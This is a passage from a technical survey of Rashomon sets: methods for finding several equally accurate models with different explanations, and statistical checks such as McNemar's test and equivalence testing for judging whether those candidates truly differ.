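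The other drawback is memory use, which *Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees* describes as immense even for sparse trees. The number of features is the main obstacle. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could compute or estimate sets of near-optimal trees, additive models and risk scores, but only for tabular data with two classes. It extends the idea to networks that classify images by comparing parts of them with learned examples, and it approximates the set instead of listing every model.

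### Changing a trained network without retraining it

Neural networks have continuous weights, so a tiny change to one near-optimal network gives another that behaves almost identically. A useful search has to skip these near-copies. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) starts from one trained network and searches for variants that keep its accuracy but make different predictions.

They leave the network's weights alone and insert *modulation layers*, which rescale and shift the values inside the network:

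h → γh + β

Here h is the value of one internal unit before its activation function, and γ and β are the numbers to search for. A single layer of 512 units has 1,024 of them. The search uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples candidates at random, ranks them, and shifts its next samples towards the better ones. CMA-ES needs no gradients, but it works poorly when searching for many numbers at once. The method therefore searches for a short vector and uses fixed random matrices to expand it into all the values of γ and β, as a referee explains in *DIVERSE reviews*.

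In the earlier two-feature example, rule A uses x₁, rule B uses x₂ and rule C uses their sum. Suppose a network has learned rule C by adding two internal units, one equal to x₁ and the other to x₂. Setting γ to zero for the second unit turns the network into rule A, and setting it to zero for the first gives rule B. Modulation can separate signals that a network has blended, which find-another-explanation could not do. But if the network has a single unit equal to x₁ + x₂, no choice of γ and β can recover either feature. The short vector restricts the search further, because the random matrices can turn it into only some combinations of γ and β.

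Eerlings and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays with and without pneumonia (PneumoniaMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). On all three, they found several accurate networks that made different predictions. They regard retraining from new random starts as the standard way to generate such a set, but claim that their method produces comparable diversity with less computation than retraining. They also compared it with *dropout*, which switches off random units of a trained network.

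This is useful evidence about predictions but weaker evidence about explanations, because *DIVERSE* measures diversity only in the networks' final outputs. When two models disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If one network errs on 1% of test images and another on 2%, they can disagree on at most 3%. Rules A and B agree on every test point in the two-feature data, so this measure would count them as the same model.

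### Sampling for different explanations

Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, instead look for near-optimal models with different *attributions*, the scores for how much each feature matters. They require a sampler to accept any reference model and any loss function, and to return a small set of near-optimal models whose attributions differ. They had proposed both requirements in a 2024 preprint, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, and argue that most known methods don't meet them.

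Their sampler is based on the *ε-subgradient*, which extends the idea of a slope by allowing an error of ε. A vector g is an ε-subgradient of the loss L at the weights w if, for all other weights v,

L(v) ≥ L(w) + g · (v − w) − ε

With g = 0, this becomes L(w) ≤ L(v) + ε for every v, which is the definition of a near-optimal model. So a model is in the near-optimal set exactly when zero is one of its ε-subgradients. For the loss L(w) = w², the ε-subgradients at w form the interval from 2w − 2√ε to 2w + 2√ε. If ε = 0.01, this interval contains zero when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, and these are the weights with a loss of at most 0.01.

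Li and colleagues tested the sampler on a synthetic quadratic problem and five real data sets. The sampled models covered a range of explanations comparable to or wider than that of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. The wider ranges presumably come from models other than the sparse trees that TreeFARMS lists, because a sample cannot cover a wider range than a complete list of the same models at the same tolerance.

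A small sample with a wide range is convenient for people reading the explanations, but it cannot prove that a feature is indispensable, because an exception may lie outside the sample. Li and colleagues also report that the attributions agreed with the known answer or with accepted domain knowledge even when the reference model was not the best one. That is reassuring about the sampler, but many users will not have the knowledge to make this comparison.

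### Networks that differ in their concepts

Attributions over thousands of pixels are hard to compare by eye. *Concept bottleneck models* are easier to compare because they first predict human-readable concepts, such as "stripes" or "tusk", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. In *Many Ways to be Right*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a group of these models that are all accurate but use concepts differently. They call the group a Rashomon slice because it is a small part of the near-optimal set.

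All the networks share a *backbone*, an image network that other researchers trained and whose weights stay frozen. Each network has its own concept predictor, final classifier and *adapters*, which are small trainable additions to the backbone's layers. The main experiments use LoRA adapters, which replace a weight matrix W with W + UV, where U and V are narrow matrices. For a 384 × 384 matrix and a width of 8, U and V together contain 6,144 numbers, compared with 147,456 in W.

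Training minimises one loss for all M models together:

max_m L_task(m) + λ [ max_m L_concept(m) − (α/M) Σ_m D(m) ]

L_task measures errors on the labels, and L_concept measures errors on the concepts. D(m) is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between model m's concept predictions and those of the other models, so the loss falls as the predictions become less alike. The weight α usually starts high and decreases as training stabilizes.

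The loss uses the worst model's errors because an average could hide a bad model. If nine models have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has 1.1, their average is 0.2, the same as for ten models at 0.2 each, but their maximum is 1.1 rather than 0.2.

The concept term and the diversity term conflict, since every model has to predict the same concept annotations while differing from the others. The models can do both by varying how strongly they predict each concept. They might also encode extra information about the label in their concept scores, which would make the explanations misleading. Feng and colleagues checked for such *leakage* on animal photographs by measuring how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. Their models scored 0.157, slightly lower than the 0.184 of similar models trained without the diversity term.

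They trained ten models on each of five data sets, with a tolerance of 0.03 for the label error and the concept error added together. They describe this as about 1.5 percentage points for each, although a model whose concepts are as good as the reference model's could be three points worse on the labels and still qualify. To measure variety, they took the ten most important concepts for each near-optimal model and counted how many different concepts appeared across all the models:

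| Method | Animals (AwA2) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 59 | 61 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| Random starts | 43 | 36 | 51 | 36 | 6 |
| Dropout | 19 | 14 | – | – | 6 |
| Separate final classifiers only | 33 | 19 | – | – | – |

A dash means that none of the method's models were near-optimal. The faces come with only six concepts, so no method could score above six on them. A method with fewer near-optimal models has fewer lists to combine, so the counts partly reflect how many models were near-optimal.

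The first version of the work included a tougher baseline with separate concept encoders. On the animal photographs, this baseline covered 67 concepts compared with the adapters' 59, but its test accuracy was 92.6% compared with their 96.2%. The later comparison omits this baseline, so it does not show that adapters give the widest variety.

Reversing the models' concept predictions gives more direct evidence that the models use different concepts. Feng and colleagues chose eight concepts relevant to tigers, such as "orange", "stripes" and "claws", and reversed the predictions for five at a time. For the same five concepts, some models lost no accuracy on tigers, while others lost up to 99.5 percentage points.

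The models also give recognisably different reasons for a prediction. When predicting "beaver", one combined "chewteeth" and "small" with the absence of desert and bush. Another relied mostly on the absence of attributes such as flying, stripes and desert. Many animals without stripes are not beavers, so a list like this makes sense only for distinguishing the 50 animals in the data set and would probably not work for a data set with other animals.

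Adapters save memory but make training slower. On the animal photographs, training ten models took 2.81 GiB of memory, 7.6% of what ten ordinary networks needed. Much of the saving comes from processing one model at a time during the backward pass, which could also be done without adapters. But training took 176 passes through the data instead of 34. Multiplying the passes by the time per pass gives about 41 hours instead of 8. On the other two data sets with published times, training took roughly 6.5 and 7.4 times as long as with random starts.

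When the researchers increased the number of models from 10 to 30 on CIFAR-10, the models became slightly less accurate and two of the three diversity measures fell.

The method needs training images annotated with concepts. Unlike expert marks, these annotations record what a picture shows without specifying what should matter for the label. People annotated the images of animals, birds and faces. For CIFAR-10, a language model proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, matched them to the images. The researchers did much the same for the skin lesions, starting from a list that GPT-4 had generated. This avoids manual annotation, but the explanations then depend on how well CLIP recognises features such as a "granular/pebbly texture". If CLIP confuses two textures, all ten models learn from the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal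 it.

### Explanations written by language models

Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, searches over written explanations. His system, RashomonLLM, works on tables of data and repeats three steps:

1. A language model reads labelled examples and writes a short list of rules. For bank customers, one rule might be that a high balance makes leaving more likely when the customer joined recently.
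2. A second prompt tells the model to predict outcomes using only those rules.
3. A third prompt shows the model its mistakes and asks it to revise the rules.

The loop stops when the prediction error stops changing much. To get different explanations, Li runs the loop from 50 differently worded prompts and hides a random 20% of the features in each round. A final step splits the explanations into single claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

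He applied the system to records from a live-streaming platform to predict whether a user would click on a stream. The first explanation linked clicks to expensive phones and predicted 66.8% of validation cases correctly. The first revision dropped the phone price and relied on users' earlier behaviour, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. Two more revisions brought it to 77.1%. On test data, the full system also reached 77.1%, one percentage point above the best specialised model. The revision step removes a claim when it causes errors in the available data, so it would keep a confound that still predicts the label in that data.

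The majority vote makes the output less useful to someone looking for rival explanations. If x₁ determined the label in 60% of the runs' explanations and x₂ did in the other 40%, the final explanation would include only x₁. Anyone who wants the alternatives has to keep the explanation from each run.

### Usefulness and truth

Li admits an explanation E to his set if it meets two conditions:

d(E, E_S) ≤ θ and f_E ∈ R(θ)

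E_S is the ground-truth explanation, the real relationships between the features and the outcome, and d measures the distance from it. The second condition requires f_E, the predictor guided by E, to be near-optimal. Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to E_S, not if it correctly describes a model.

With real data nobody knows E_S, so nobody can check the first condition directly. Li's proof that such explanations exist therefore assumes that accuracy guarantees closeness to the truth:

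L(f_E) − L(f*) ≥ ψ(d(E, E_S))

Here ψ is an increasing function with ψ(0) = 0. In words, an explanation far from the truth cannot produce a near-optimal predictor.

The two-feature example violates this assumption. "The label is the sign of x₁" and "the label is the sign of x₂" both give perfect predictions, so the left side is zero for both. Both explanations would then have to be at distance zero from the truth, although they contradict each other. The definition also limits how much the explanations in the set can differ. If d is a proper distance, two explanations within θ of the same truth are at most 2θ apart, so the set can contain only variations on one account.

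Li also proves that the system can find every explanation in the set, but the proof assumes that the system's runs end up arbitrarily close to each of them. He proposes checking this assumption by looking at how varied the resulting explanations are. This check could reveal an obvious lack of variety, but it could not show that the system had found every explanation.

The experiments support a weaker conclusion. In a simulation, Li generated credit scores from a known formula with four features and gave GPT-4o explanations of varying quality. GPT-4o's prediction error was 5.97 without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the exact one. Better explanations led to better predictions, but the four features varied independently, so none could stand in for another, whereas in real data with a confound, one feature can.

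For real data, Li removes the feature an explanation ranks highly and measures how much the predictions worsen. On the bank data, performance (AUC) fell by 0.039, compared with 0.023 for explanations from a single prompt. A confound would also pass this test. In Decoy MNIST, for example, the shade of a grey swatch indicates the digit in training, so removing the swatches would hurt a network that relies on them.

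Li also replaced the explanations for the streaming data with irrelevant text of the same length, and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.1%. This is good evidence that the gain comes at least partly from the content of the explanations, rather than from the extra text alone. A harder test would use a rival explanation based on another feature that predicts equally well. The experiment also does not show that the language model follows each rule it receives. Reversing a single rule and seeing whether the predictions change accordingly would help test this. Li warns that language models can produce fluent rationalisations, and recommends checking the explanations before using them.

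### Coverage, cost and the choice of model class

The methods differ most in how much of the near-optimal set they can reach:

| Method | Kind of model | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeFARMS | Sparse decision trees | Every near-optimal tree | Memory grows steeply with the number of features |
| DIVERSE | A trained neural network | Variants that modulation can reach | Many trial evaluations, but no retraining |
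| Subgradient sampler | Any reference model and loss | A small sample with varied attributions | Up to about 100 times fewer models than TreeFARMS |
| Concept models with adapters | Image networks with a concept layer | Usually ten models | 7.6% of the memory but about 5 to 7 times the training time of random starts |
| RashomonLLM | Language models applied to tables | Explanations reached from 50 prompts | About 20 minutes per training round on eight H200 processors |

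For a table with a modest number of features, listing the near-optimal trees is the best place to start, because the list is complete and anyone can read the trees. An analyst can also use the list to test a sampler, by running it on the same set of trees and counting how many it misses. Large networks have no such check, so failing to find another near-optimal model there is only weak evidence that none exists.

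Even a complete list covers only one class of model. Rules A and B are each a tree with one question, "is x₁ positive?" or "is x₂ positive?". Rule C has a diagonal boundary, which a tree can only approximate in steps, using many questions, so a list of sparse trees would omit it even though it fits the data just as well.

*CASHomon Sets* (2026) searches for near-optimal models across several model classes and their settings. Its algorithm uses the results from models already tried to choose which ones to try next. It also estimates the accuracy threshold as it searches, because the best achievable loss is unknown at the start. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm matched or outperformed simpler search methods at finding near-optimal models. Feature importance varied across model classes, which casts doubt on the common practice of interpreting a data set through only one class.

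## Checking that candidates are equally accurate and different

Before anyone interprets the candidates or chooses among them, analysts can test for three problems. The candidates may not be equally accurate, so that some of their differences are just mistakes. They may all follow one rule in slightly different forms. Even if the candidates are equally accurate and follow different rules, the explanations may describe the models badly.

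### Choosing the tolerance

Analysts should fix the tolerance before they see the candidates' scores. Otherwise they can widen it until a favourite qualifies. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their work on concept models, recommends setting the selection criteria in advance and reporting the whole set alongside any model chosen from it.

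One way to choose a tolerance is to decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable for the application. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) measures this loss as a proportional increase in risk, whereas most of the studies described so far use an absolute increase. If the best model errs on 5% of cases, a proportional tolerance of 10% admits models with up to 5.5% error, and an absolute tolerance of 0.01 admits models with up to 6%. If the best model errs on 30% of cases, the limits are 33% and 31%.

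Another way is to admit every model whose error rate cannot be distinguished from the best model's on the test data. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks on medical images for each of 20 combinations of data set and architecture, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. They calculated a confidence interval for each network's error rate and admitted every network whose interval overlapped that of the best one. On 3,421 blood cell test images, the best ResNet50 network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the limit for admission was 1.4%. On 156 breast ultrasound test images, the best error rate was 9.6% and the limit was 21.8%.

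A network that makes twice as many mistakes is not equally accurate in any useful sense. It qualifies only because 156 images are too few to show that it is less accurate. Setting the tolerance by how much extra error is acceptable in the application is therefore safer. Statistics can then show whether there are enough cases to tell if a network is within that tolerance.

The typical candidate may also use up most of the tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that as a data set grows, the average accuracy of the near-optimal models approaches the lowest accuracy the tolerance allows. This happens because there are far more ways to get ten extra cases wrong than one. Training does not draw evenly from these models, but someone who allows a loss of one percentage point could still lose about that much accuracy.

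### Held-out data

Candidates should meet the accuracy requirement on cases not used in training, and then keep their accuracy on a second held-out set. Lockfisch and colleagues found that a network's validation score poorly predicted its test score.

Luck explains part of the difference in scores. A model that is right 94% of the time has a standard error of about 0.75 points on 1,000 cases. Among 100 such models with independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 1.9 points above its true accuracy. Keeping only models within one point of that score would exclude most of the others, even though all are equally accurate. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller, and testing them on new cases would show by how much.

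Near-duplicates can also spoil a held-out set, because a network could score well on held-out images by remembering near-identical ones from training. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) compared networks on 4,000 endoscopy images and kept near-identical images on the same side of each cross-validation split.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose model P is right on 940 of 1,000 held-out cases and model Q on 930. Because both models classified the same cases, an analyst can count how often each was right when the other was wrong:

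| | Q right | Q wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P right | 920 | 20 |
| P wrong | 10 | 50 |

The 970 cases on which both are right or both are wrong do not favour either model. As *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains, only the other 30 bear on which is more accurate. If P and Q were equally accurate, each of those 30 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 measures how far the split is from even:

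χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 10)² / (20 + 10) = 3.33

Here b and c are the numbers of cases that only P or only Q gets right. Equally accurate models produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Since 3.33 is below this, the test does not show that P and Q differ in accuracy. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for small samples. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does so, and here the correction lowers the statistic to 2.70.

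A test that treats the two scores as independent samples would give only 0.82, because it ignores the models' shared mistakes. The tutorial *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) prefers McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers. The choice of test can change the result a great deal. For abdominal scans and one architecture, Lockfisch and colleagues could distinguish the best network from only 2 of the other 49 by comparing intervals, but from 43 by using McNemar's test on the test images. Some of that difference may be luck, since the reference network was the one with the best score.

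### Why a failed test does not prove equality

The statistic of 3.33 does not show that P and Q are equally accurate. If the same percentages came from 2,000 cases, the split would be 40 to 20 and the statistic would be 6.67, well above the threshold. The difference in accuracy would be the same, but there would be enough cases to detect it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a simulated example in which McNemar's test detected a real difference about 25% of the time with 500 cases and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

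To support a claim that two candidates are equally accurate, an analyst has to show that any difference between them is small, not just fail to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends *equivalence testing*, in which the analyst declares a margin in advance and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely inside it. For P and Q, the difference is 1 point and the interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. The data therefore support equality within 2 points but not within 1.

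The number of cases needed depends on how often the models differ in correctness, p_d, and on the margin m. For an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal, it is

n = ( (1.645 + 1.282) · √p_d / m )²

With p_d = 0.03 and a margin of 0.01, the required sample is about 2,570 cases. Singh's tables use 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives 1,855. With that many cases, truly equal models would pass only about 60% of the time, rather than the 80% he intends, because the interval can extend past the margin on either side. Both figures assume a true difference of zero, and any real difference would require more cases.

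Asare and colleagues ran such a test on two architectures. ResNet50 was right on 92.12% of the endoscopy images and a vision transformer on 91.70%. The interval for the difference, −0.33 to 1.18 points, was within their margin of 3 points. Most comparisons offer weaker evidence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model matched its original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

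Two equally accurate models can get different cases right. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) warns against using McNemar's test to measure agreement. If each of two models is right on 300 cases that the other gets wrong, the statistic is zero, even though they disagree on 600 cases. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 compressed models had exactly the same accuracy as their originals, but 128 of those answered a different set of questions correctly.

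### Subgroups

Two models can both be 94% accurate overall while one is much less accurate on a small group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are patients with a rare condition. One model could get 25 of them wrong and make 35 mistakes elsewhere, while another gets 3 wrong and makes 57 elsewhere. Both make 60 mistakes, but on the rare condition the first is 50% accurate and the second is 94% accurate.

One remedy is to require candidates to meet several standards at once. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* adopts a definition with a separate tolerance for each performance measure, and these measures can include accuracy on each subgroup. Measuring subgroup accuracy requires a record of who belongs to each subgroup, and the results are imprecise for small groups. In a group of 50 patients, each mistake changes accuracy by two percentage points.

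The differences can be large even among candidates from one training run. Feng and colleagues trained ten models with similar accuracy on photographs of faces, then measured how much each model's rate of recognising positive cases differed between two groups. The gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. They present this as a chance to pick a fairer model without losing accuracy. But the smallest of the ten gaps is partly luck, so it needs confirmation on fresh data.

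### How much accurate models can disagree

High accuracy limits how different two models' predictions can be. Their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, so two binary classifiers that each err on at most 5% of cases can disagree on at most 10%. For two classes, the exact rate of disagreement is e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of cases that both get wrong. For P and Q this is 6% + 7% − 2 × 5% = 3%, which matches the 30 cases in the table. Two classifiers with 5% error reach 10% disagreement only if they never err on the same case.

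The limit applies only to cases from the distribution on which the errors were measured. In the two-feature example, rule A (the sign of x₁) and rule B (the sign of x₂) never disagree on the original distribution, but they disagree on any case where the two signs differ. The more accurate the candidates are, the less an analyst can learn from ordinary test cases about how they differ.

### Measuring difference

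Analysts compare models by their parameters, predictions, attributions (scores for how much each feature matters) or responses to changed inputs. Each of these comparisons can overstate or understate how much the models differ.

| Comparison | Variety that is not there | Variety that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes many weights but no predictions. | The scores x₁ and x₁ + 0.01·x₂ have almost equal weights. If x₁ is around 1 and x₂ is in the thousands, the second depends mostly on x₂. |
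| Predictions | Two models use the same measurement with cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.52, so they disagree on cases in between. | Rules A and B give the same label to every ordinary test point. |
| Attributions | One model uses a length in centimetres and another the same length in inches, so their lists of important features do not overlap. | Two models both rank age first, but in one the risk keeps rising with age and in the other it falls after 80. |
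| Responses to changed inputs | Two networks agree on all realistic images but respond differently to random noise. | At (3, 1), lowering x₂ by 0.1 changes neither rule A's label nor rule B's. |

Optimising a measure during training can make these errors worse, because models can learn to exploit its flaws. Networks can satisfy a gradient penalty through their gradients on pixels that never vary, and a model and its exact opposite disagree everywhere although they use the same features. It is therefore best to judge candidates by at least one measure that training did not optimise. Feng and colleagues trained their models to have dissimilar concept predictions, so low similarity between those predictions is weak evidence of success. They also compared which concepts each model used for its final prediction, a measure that training did not directly target.

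Interpreting a measure of agreement also requires knowing what value means no agreement. *Rashomon in the Streets* compared models that predict a car's actions from driving scenes. With a tolerance of 5%, all 100 boosted-tree models qualified, but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks did. The models' agreement (kappa) on which few features were most important was between 0.6 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the ranking of all 42 to 45 features, measured from 0 to 1, averaged only 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the graph networks.

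The gap between these results may be smaller than it looks. The version of kappa the paper cites treats 50% agreement as chance. But if two models each picked one important feature out of 42 at random, they would agree that at least 40 were unimportant, and their expected kappa would be about 0.91. With five random picks each, it would be about 0.58. High agreement on a short list may therefore mean little unless analysts compare it with the agreement expected from random lists.

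### The random-seed baseline

Two networks trained in the ordinary way from different random seeds already differ, so a method that claims to find different explanations should produce more variety than they do, at the same accuracy and on the same cases. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that gives a rough baseline for predictions. Independently trained networks disagree about as often as they err, if their combined probabilities are well calibrated. Two ordinary networks with 5% error would then disagree on about 5% of cases, so a specially trained pair that disagrees on 6% adds little variety.

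Apicella and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements of this baseline. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular data sets and two image collections, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, only the units that dropout switched off, or everything at once. They then measured how much the models' most important features overlapped.

Varying the data order or dropout generally produced more similar attributions than varying the starting weights. Pools that varied everything were close to those that varied only the starting weights. A baseline with fixed starting weights would therefore understate ordinary variation and make a new method look better than it is. The differences were clearest on tabular data and weaker on images. The researchers used different architectures for the two kinds of data, so they could not tell whether the data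 or the architecture was responsible.

The baseline also has to contain the same number of models as the set under test. On up to about 50% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, at least two of the near-optimal networks disagreed. These networks had an error of about 14%, so no single pair could disagree on much more than about 30% of the images. The 50% figure is higher because each of many networks can add a few disagreements, so comparing it with the disagreement between two candidates would be misleading.

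Small pools of models also give unstable results. When Apicella and colleagues repeatedly resampled their models, the estimated share of models within the tolerance typically varied by about 10 percentage points with 10 models and 3 points with 100. Most researchers can't train 100 large networks, but they can at least report how much their baseline varies.

### Testing whether a model uses a feature

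If an explanation names the most important feature, an analyst can change only that feature, keep the model fixed, and record how much the output changes. Changing a feature that the explanation ranks low should have less effect.

Asare and colleagues tested whether models relied on a small inset picture that the endoscope's guidance system adds to some images. The inset is not part of the patient's body, but it could reveal how the image was taken. MobileViT-S, a compact transformer, had the highest accuracy on the test images, at 95.5%. When the researchers covered the inset, its accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points, while ResNet50's did not change significantly. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked MobileViT-S, the model that depended on the inset.

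Covering part of an image can hurt a network's performance even if the network doesn't rely on the covered feature, because it may never have seen a blank rectangle. One check is to cover an equally large area elsewhere and compare the effects. Another is to fill the original area in several ways, for example with grey or with a patch from another image. If the effect depends heavily on the filling, it may come from the alteration rather than the missing feature.

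Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that the model depends on. Suppose a model predicts "camel" if it detects either a hump or sand. In a photograph with both, removing only the hump or replacing only the sand leaves the prediction unchanged, but doing both changes it. Testing features that carry the same information therefore requires changing them together. Retraining after removing a feature tests whether accurate prediction needs that feature. It doesn't show whether the original model used it, because the new model can switch to another feature.

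### Metamorphic tests

*Metamorphic testing* comes from software engineering, where testers often do not know a program's correct output but do know how two outputs should be related. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies the idea to explanations, where the correct answer is also usually unknown.

They trained 85 models from six families to predict Californian house prices from 8 features and the quality of red wines from 11. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the lowest. That left 16 models for the houses, all boosted trees, and 27 for the wines, a mixture of boosted trees and forests. They explained the predictions with LIME, described earlier, and with SHAP, which divides each prediction's difference from the average prediction among the features. For 50 test inputs per data set, they shifted features by a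 set amount and checked five relations. The table gives the share of violations.

| Expected relation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wines: SHAP | Wines: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
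| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| Changing a feature rated irrelevant leaves the prediction and the explanation almost unchanged | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features have the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations usually identified a feature that mattered, but the sizes of their scores were unreliable. The result for models with different top features matters most for finding rival explanations. If explanations were unrelated to the models' behaviour, each model would respond more to its own top feature half the time, and both would do so a quarter of the time, giving a violation rate of 75%. The researchers found a rate close to this. They conclude that differences between explanations in a near-optimal set often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

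That conclusion rests on few comparisons. With SHAP, only 10% to 12% of the pairs had different top features. With LIME, only 3% did for the houses and less than 1% for the wines, too few to calculate a rate. Nobody had trained these models to differ, and in many pairs the top two features may have been nearly tied.

A violation does not always mean that an explanation is wrong, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model might compute 3x₁ + x₂ from independent features that both average zero. At the input (0, 2), SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 2, because only x₂ moves this prediction away from the average. But raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by 3, while raising x₂ by 1 changes it by 1. Both results are correct, but SHAP measures each feature's contribution to this prediction, while the test measures the output's sensitivity to each feature.

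LIME's nearly unanimous results on the wines could mean either that one feature dominates in all 27 models or that LIME's simple local models hide the differences. Altering the features that SHAP ranks first would help to show which explanation is right.

### A checklist of failures

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| A candidate qualified by luck | Its accuracy drops on a second held-out set. |
| There are too few cases to call two models equal | The 90% interval for their difference extends beyond the declared margin. |
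| A candidate fails a small group | Overall accuracy matches, but accuracy on the group does not. |
| The candidates are ordinary variations of one rule | They differ no more than the same number of models from random seeds. |
| The candidates use copies of the same information | Their attributions differ, but they respond alike to realistic changes. |
| Test cases hide a real difference | Predictions match until someone changes the correlated features separately. |
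| An explanation does not describe its model | Changing low-ranked features moves the output more than changing high-ranked ones. |
| An alteration is unrealistic | The effect depends on what replaces the feature. |
| A model can use either of two features | Changing each alone has no effect, but changing both does. |

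## What the variety shows about underdetermination

Suppose two candidates have passed these checks. They are equally accurate within the tolerance and their explanations describe them correctly, but they predict different labels for at least one possible input, so their rules are incompatible. The data, the model class and the tolerance together therefore do not determine the rule. This is *underdetermination*, where the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

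Two rules that fit are enough to prove underdetermination, but only for that combination of data, rule class and tolerance. In the two-feature example, rule A uses the sign of x₁, rule B the sign of x₂ and rule C the sign of their sum, and all three fit every training point. Adding a training point at (3, −1) with a plus label would rule out B at a tolerance of zero and leave A and C. Dropping x₂ from the data would leave only A, but because of the analyst's choice of inputs rather than any evidence.

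### Conclusions that do not follow

Equal accuracy does not make the candidates equally likely to be right. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two rules after an analyst has seen the data:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [ P(data | A) / P(data | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ]

If both rules predict the observed labels equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. An analyst who had good reason to think rule A nine times as likely as rule B should still think so. Training may produce one rule more often than another, but that alone is not a good reason to think the rule more likely. On the collages, for example, ordinary training always produced models that relied on the digit, although the other three tiles predicted the label just as well.

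An underdetermined problem can still have a right answer. If someone labelled the points by looking at x₁, rule A is right, even though nobody could work that out from the points alone. The candidates may also all be wrong, because the labels might depend on both features or on something that nobody recorded.

The number of candidates is a poor measure of ambiguity. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 *bootstrap* samples from an artificial data set of 124 observations. Each sample consisted of 124 random draws with replacement, so some observations appeared several times and others not at all. The number of near-optimal models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand across these samples. The count also depends on how the model class represents rules. In the earlier example with cows and camels, seven near-optimal trees expressed only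 three rules.

Nor does a failed search prove that a rule is unique, as the sequential search showed by stopping at rule C.

### Noisy labels and missing cases

A near-optimal set can be large for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Rudin and colleagues describe a theory that starts with noise in the labels, as when two people with identical credit records behave differently. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from sample to sample, which widens the gap between training and test performance. Analysts who notice the overfitting switch to a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of that class is near-optimal. On this theory, some of the variety comes from the analyst's sensible decision to use simpler models. Researchers have proved parts of the theory in specific cases.

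The two-feature data contain no noise, and the variety there comes from the missing combinations. More data from the same source would help in the noisy case, because larger samples give more precise estimates of small differences in accuracy. But a million more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand would not help separate the animal from the background.

### Two measurements of one condition

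Models with incompatible rules can still fit the same account of the world. For example, suppose one model uses urea and another uses creatinine, the two kidney measurements in the intensive-care study. They will give different predictions for a patient in whom only one of the two is high, yet both fit the medical claim that kidney failure raises the risk of death. The data don't determine which measurement to use.

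The pneumonia records are different because they fit two rival causal claims, that asthma protects people and that hospitals gave patients with asthma better care. They can look the same as the earlier case in a table of data, because in both, two columns are correlated and predict the same outcome. To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to ask whether the candidate explanations predict different results from an intervention, such as withdrawing the extra care, which can't be determined by counting the features on which two models differ.

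### Model class reliance

Underdetermination is easier to measure for one feature at a time. Fisher and colleagues start with the scrambling measure from the credit example, which for a single model f is

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

Here e_orig is the model's ordinary expected loss, and e_switch is its expected loss when each example gets the feature's value from another, independently drawn example. The switch breaks the feature's connection with the outcome but keeps the feature's overall distribution. A value of 1 means no reliance. Values below 1 are possible when a model has the direction of an effect wrong, because scrambling the feature then improves the model's predictions.

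*Model class reliance* is the range of this number over the near-optimal set:

[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] for f in R(ε)

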